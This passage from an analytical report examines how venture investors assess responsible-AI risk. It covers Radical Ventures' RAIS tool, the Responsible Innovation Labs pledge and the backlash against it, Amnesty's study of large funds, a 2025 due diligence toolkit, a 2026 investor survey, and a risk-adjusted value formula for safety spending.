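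The drawback is that founders would be rating their own companies. They want the company to look safe, and a founder working alone has nobody to object to a generous rating. The same register could still be useful to both sides if the founders filled it in first and the investor then rated the threats separately. The threats they rated most differently would be a good place to start the conversation.

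No startup is publicly known to have used RAIS either, so we can't tell whether Rojas was right about startups. There is somewhat more support for his forecast that investors would make their own tools. Investor groups produced others, including a 2025 due diligence toolkit from ReframeVenture, ImpactVC and Project Liberty Institute, announced in Project Liberty's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI*. But these were coalitions, and Rojas was talking about individual firms. The existence of a new toolkit also doesn't show whether its makers wanted publicity or thought the earlier tools inadequate.

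His remark about branding is in tension with Radical's plan, since Morris and Rosenberg wanted every fund's version to be unique. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a fund that has carefully adapted the framework from one that has added its logo to the spreadsheet and then ignored it. The test is whether the framework has ever changed the terms of a deal or stopped one. Even Radical has not publicly met that test, since it has not said that RAIS led to any of its rejections.

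Vector later published separate guidance for people who build AI products. On 27 March 2025 Chong and Chatrath (2025), in *Principles in Action*, announced a playbook for entrepreneurs, product managers, designers, technical leads and experts in the fields where a product will be used. They wrote that many product teams recognise the importance of responsible AI but lack the expertise to practise it.

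The playbook covers five stages of a product's life: ideation, development, testing, deployment and post-deployment. It begins with the question of whether a team should use AI at all. Investors often meet a company after its founders have answered that question, and they have usually made their first investment long before the final stage, when customers are using the product and unexpected problems appear. Product teams can therefore use the playbook at stages where a pre-investment check like RAIS is little help.

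Chong and Chatrath traced Vector Institute's playbook, *Principles in Action*, to the institute's experience building AI products with its partners, and did not mention RAIS. The playbook describes its guidance as a link between the institute's AI Trust and Safety Principles and technical tools such as CyclOps. RAIS drew on the same principles, but there is no evidence that the playbook was developed from it.

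## What later investor tools and surveys show about voluntary AI checks

Radical's decision to give RAIS away made sense only if other funds would check AI risks voluntarily once they had a usable tool. Several other groups acted on the same assumption over the next three years, and one of them surveyed investors about their practices.

### A public pledge from venture funds

On 14 November 2023, two weeks after RAIS came out, the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) published voluntary AI commitments for startups and their investors. Hemant Taneja, managing director of the venture firm General Catalyst, founded RIL with two former executives of the payments company Stripe, according to Confino (2023), in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use*. The US Commerce Department gave RIL feedback, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appeared at the launch.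 Morris and Rosenberg, who called the coalition Responsible AI Labs, had already described Radical as a signatory on 31 October.

The five commitments below follow the wording in Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab*. The examples come from Sherry's *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*.

1. Secure organisational buy-in on responsible AI, for example through regular meetings of people from every part of the company.
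2. Foster trust through transparency. A startup might publish a model card, a short document on how people use a model and how it performed in safety tests.
3. Forecast AI risks and benefits, including a model's reliability, security and bias.
4. Audit and test to ensure product safety. This can include monitoring for errors and keeping people involved in decisions.
5. Make regular and ongoing improvements, with new forecasts and tests as the product changes.

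Investors promised less than startups did. According to Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023), a study of venture funds, they agreed to "make reasonable efforts" to encourage portfolio companies to adopt the commitments, to consult the commitments during due diligence, and to foster responsible practices. Six weeks before the launch, Confino had described a firmer arrangement, in which signatories would disclose safety evaluations and submit to regular audits.

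Thirty-five investors signed the pledge at the start, according to Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023). Lowenstein Sandler's *AI Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development* (2024) reported more than 100 signatories by 15 February 2024, though that count includes others in the technology industry as well as funds. Nobody enforces the pledge. RIL's executive director, Gaurab Bansal, hoped founders and investors would hold each other to it, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023).

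A pledge of this kind shows the public which funds signed, but it gives no information about particular startups. A signatory could carry out its promise about due diligence by using RAIS, which produces a detailed register of one company's risks that only the fund sees. RIL also published the Responsible AI Protocol, a how-to guide with advice on setting up responsible AI teams and running safety tests. The guide covers how a startup governs itself, which no public description of RAIS mentions. Outsiders can't use either the pledge or a private register to find out whether a fund ever changed a decision.

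### The reaction from founders

Some founders objected at once. PYMNTS (2023) reported that people in the field had pulled out of meetings with funds that signed, and quoted one chief executive who called the signatories a "very helpful list to not accept money from". Critics feared that the pledge would endanger open-source AI research and help large companies shape regulation in their favour. GovTech's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles With Federal Backing* reported that Marc Andreessen reposted the announcement with the words "Absolutely not".

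Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group Fast.AI, made the more technical objection that nobody can ensure the safety of a general-purpose model and that trying to do so would probably reduce safety. He was right that nobody can ensure it, because the maker of such a model cannot test every use that customers will find for it. The objection is weaker for a startup that sells one product for one purpose, such as ranking job applicants. It is also weaker against RAIS, since an investor who rates a threat's likelihood is not promising that it won't happen.

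Other critics told the signatories that venture investors were not equipped to audit AI models. Taneja replied the next day, stressing the importance of open source and distinguishing a company's internal governance from regulation. In the reply PYMNTS reported, he did not address whether investors had the skills.

The protest shows that talking publicly about AI safety can hurt a fund, though how much is unclear because PYMNTS did not say how many meetings were cancelled. More signatories joined over the following three months, so the protest evidently did not deter everyone. Those who signed later may also have noticed how little the pledge required.

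### Amnesty's study of the largest funds

In late 2023 Amnesty International and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks companies' effects on human rights, published a study of what big investors in generative AI were doing. It covered the ten largest venture funds with at least one investment in the field, along with two accelerators, which are programmes that invest in and train very young companies. All 12 were American, and they included Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Y Combinator.

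Radical was not among the ten funds. The smallest of them managed about US$7.7 billion, compared with the US$550 million fund Radical was raising that year.

The researchers read each firm's website and wrote to all 12 in May and again in November 2023. None replied. The researchers then scored each firm out of 16 on its public commitments, formal policies, due diligence and support for portfolio companies. Nine firms scored zero. General Catalyst scored 6, Insight Partners 8 and the accelerator Techstars 12. Only Techstars said it checked for human rights problems before investing.

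A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and Amnesty International acknowledged that some funds may have checks they do not publish. This method could miss checks like those Radical used before it released RAIS.

The scores could also overstate what a firm did. General Catalyst earned one of its 6 points for signing the RIL commitments and another for working with RIL, although it gave no details of the support its companies received. It also got a point for due diligence, despite a note that it had disclosed nothing about whether it checked for such problems. The study is therefore better evidence of what funds were willing to say than of what they did. Still, none of the 12 firms described any private checks, though each had two chances to do so.

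Amnesty judged the firms by the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, an international standard for how companies should find, prevent and answer for harm to people. It wanted funds to report publicly on the risks they found and what they did about them, and to sell their stake responsibly if a serious harm could not be fixed. RAIS is less demanding, since a fund can complete the register and invest without telling anyone. Amnesty's recommendations overlap more with Radical's separate term-sheet clause on ethical AI, because they include a term-sheet commitment to respect human rights.

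### A new toolkit in December 2025

Two years later, three organisations released the Responsible AI Due Diligence Toolkit for venture investors. Reframe Venture runs a responsible investment network of more than 500 venture investors and 150 LPs. ImpactVC is a network for funds that seek social benefits as well as profit, and Project Liberty Institute works on data and AI policy. They developed the toolkit through a working group, interviews and events with investors on three continents.

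The toolkit is a set of questions that a fund can add to its existing checks and adjust for a company's sector and stage. The questions help an investor find a company's strengths and blind spots, and see how its choices of data and suppliers affect its resilience, its users' trust and its legal compliance. RAIS's three areas of risk cover some of the same ground. The toolkit's clearest addition is its attention to dependence on other companies' models. According to Project Liberty, LPs increasingly expect funds to make sure that startups keep meaningful control over their data and models.

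The published descriptions of the toolkit mention no scores. An investor would finish with answers and follow-up questions, while a RAIS user would also have a rating for each threat. Omitting scores avoids the false precision of multiplied ratings but makes it harder for a committee to see which problem matters most. Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) told investors that the toolkit was "not a form to send directly to founders". Radical had similarly warned against treating RAIS as a checklist.

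Neither Project Liberty's announcement nor Reframe Venture's newsletter credits RAIS. Project Liberty called the toolkit "pioneering" at the release. Three months later, Fehlinger (2026) described it in *Pioneering VC Survey* as the first practical framework designed specifically for venture capital investment processes. This is wrong unless "practical" has an unusually narrow meaning, because Radical had published a spreadsheet for the same purpose in October 2023 and had also called it practical.

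The mistake suggests that RAIS was not well known. The three organisations had consulted hundreds of funds, LPs and academics, and if many of those funds had used RAIS, someone would probably have mentioned it. In ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI*, written before the toolkit's release, Fehlinger had also surveyed the available guidance. He named a 298-page international safety report and the OECD's AI principles, and argued that investors struggled to turn such resources into tools for investment committees. He did not mention RAIS, which Radical had made for that purpose.

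But organisations often claim to be first without checking carefully. Bansal told Axios he thought RIL's commitments and protocol were the first built for startups and their investors, although Radical, an RIL signatory, had released RAIS two weeks earlier. Fehlinger may also have known about RAIS and decided that one firm's spreadsheet did not count. Fehlinger's claim is reasonable evidence that RAIS had not become a standard by 2026, but weak evidence about how many investors had heard of it.

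### The 2026 survey

The same three organisations surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. They also interviewed 30 venture investors and LPs. Fehlinger published the main results in March 2026, and Oliver Nixon, who led the research at Reframe Venture, gave more figures in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*.

| Response | Share of investors |
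|---|---|
| Companies with stronger responsible AI practices are more likely to succeed financially | 73% |
| The same view, among investors with more than five years' experience | 83% |
| There is an investment opportunity in companies that make responsibility central | 84% |
| Their own firm's AI risk assessment is good | 14% |
| Their firm has enough expertise in responsible AI | 27% |
| Their firm includes responsible AI in due diligence | Fewer than half |

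The due diligence figure has the weakest support. It comes from UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026), a blog post that gives no exact percentage. Henry Philipson, who wrote the post, helps to lead a Reframe Venture programme and so had good access to the results, but neither Fehlinger's nor Nixon's account includes the figure. All three accounts support the 73 per cent figure, and both Nixon and Philipson give the 14 per cent figure.

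The sample is small. If everyone answered the question, 14 per cent is eight people. Even with a random sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 26 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the sample was not random. The organisers distributed the survey through the Reframe Venture and ImpactVC networks, whose members have already shown an interest in responsible investment. In early December Reframe Venture told its readers that it had 50 replies and wanted 100. It ended up with 56, and the people who replied were probably more interested in the subject than those who did not.

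The 73 per cent figure is therefore probably too high for venture capital as a whole. The organisers also had an interest in the result, since they promote responsible AI as an investment opportunity and Reframe Venture offers training in it.

The low figures for practice are more persuasive because self-selection probably inflates them. Fewer than half of this unusually interested group check for responsible AI, so the share among all venture funds is probably lower still. The 14 per cent is harder to interpret, because people who know a subject well may judge their own firm more harshly than newcomers would.

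The results support part of Radical's reasoning. Rojas had said that investors new to AI might not know what to ask, and most of those surveyed agreed that they lacked expertise. By contrast, 74 per cent felt confident about environmental, social and governance issues in general, where funds have had years of practice and regular questions from LPs. RAIS and RIL's protocol had been available for about two years by the time of the survey, so free tools had not solved the problem. Some investors had presumably never heard of them. Others may have needed help that a spreadsheet can't provide, such as a colleague who can tell a good bias test from a poor one.

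The survey can't show whether the new toolkit helped, because it closed about two months after the toolkit came out. Nixon wrote in ImpactAlpha that interest in the toolkit was growing fast, but gave no numbers.

### Whether due diligence can change companies

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes the most developed case for relying on investors. It argues that insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence can each make unsafe AI more expensive for the company that builds it. In due diligence, if investors see a badly tested product as a worse investment, its founders will raise less money or give up more of the company, so they have a reason to test it properly beforehand.

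Tomei and colleagues express an investor's view of risk with a standard formula:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value of an investment. E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) measures how widely the possible returns vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation.

In a hypothetical example, a fund expects to make US$30 million from a startup, with a σ of US$40 million. A safety programme would reduce σ to US$30 million but also reduce the expected return to US$27 million. For a cautious fund with a λ of 0.5, the programme would raise the investment's value from US$10 million to US$12 million, so the fund would want the startup to adopt it. For a fund with a λ of 0.1, the value would fall from US$26 million to US$24 million, so the fund would prefer that the startup not adopt it.

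Tomei and colleagues say that λ is low when investors are excited about AI. Due diligence would then have the least effect during a boom, when many new companies are getting funding. They note that the formula leaves out harm to other people unless the investor adds it, and that it may miss legal and ethical risks. They do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

The formula also fits venture capital poorly. It counts an unexpectedly large profit as risk, just like a loss, but a venture fund depends on a few enormous successes and can lose no more than it invested. Many funds will therefore accept or even seek variation in returns that other investors would pay to avoid. A safety programme appeals to these funds mainly if it makes a big success more likely.

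That can happen when customers care about safety. Nixon reported that large companies increasingly expect reliable systems and clear handling of data before they buy, especially in health care, defence and finance. A fund that asks a medical startup for its test results is preparing it for questions that hospitals will ask anyway, so the founders have little reason to resent the request. Customers are unlikely to ask about harm to a rejected job applicant or a person whose photograph went into a training set without permission. A fund that insists on fixing those harms may lose the deal to one that invests without requiring the change.

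Common standards would make that harder. Tomei and colleagues favour standardised disclosures about AI systems, which would let investors compare companies. If every fund writes its own version of RAIS, as Radical expected, founders face different questions at each fund, and one fund's scores are of little use to another.

LPs could also put pressure on many funds at once. In a study described in Project Liberty Institute's *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI*, 88 per cent of the LPs who responded were interested in having data and AI due diligence questions to put to venture funds. About half of the investors in the 2026 survey expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised a fund. The effect of such questions depends on how closely LPs examine the answers. Pandian and Dunbar, who work for the responsible investment network PRI, suspected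 that most LP checks on venture funds' environmental and social practices remained "light touch". An LP would learn much more from seeing a few completed risk registers, with the companies' names removed, than from asking whether a fund had a policy.

Amnesty called on governments to legally require venture firms to conduct human rights due diligence, and to let public pension funds invest only in firms that already do it well. A Canadian version of the pension rule would have applied to Radical's own fundraising, since public pension investors backed its 2019 fund.
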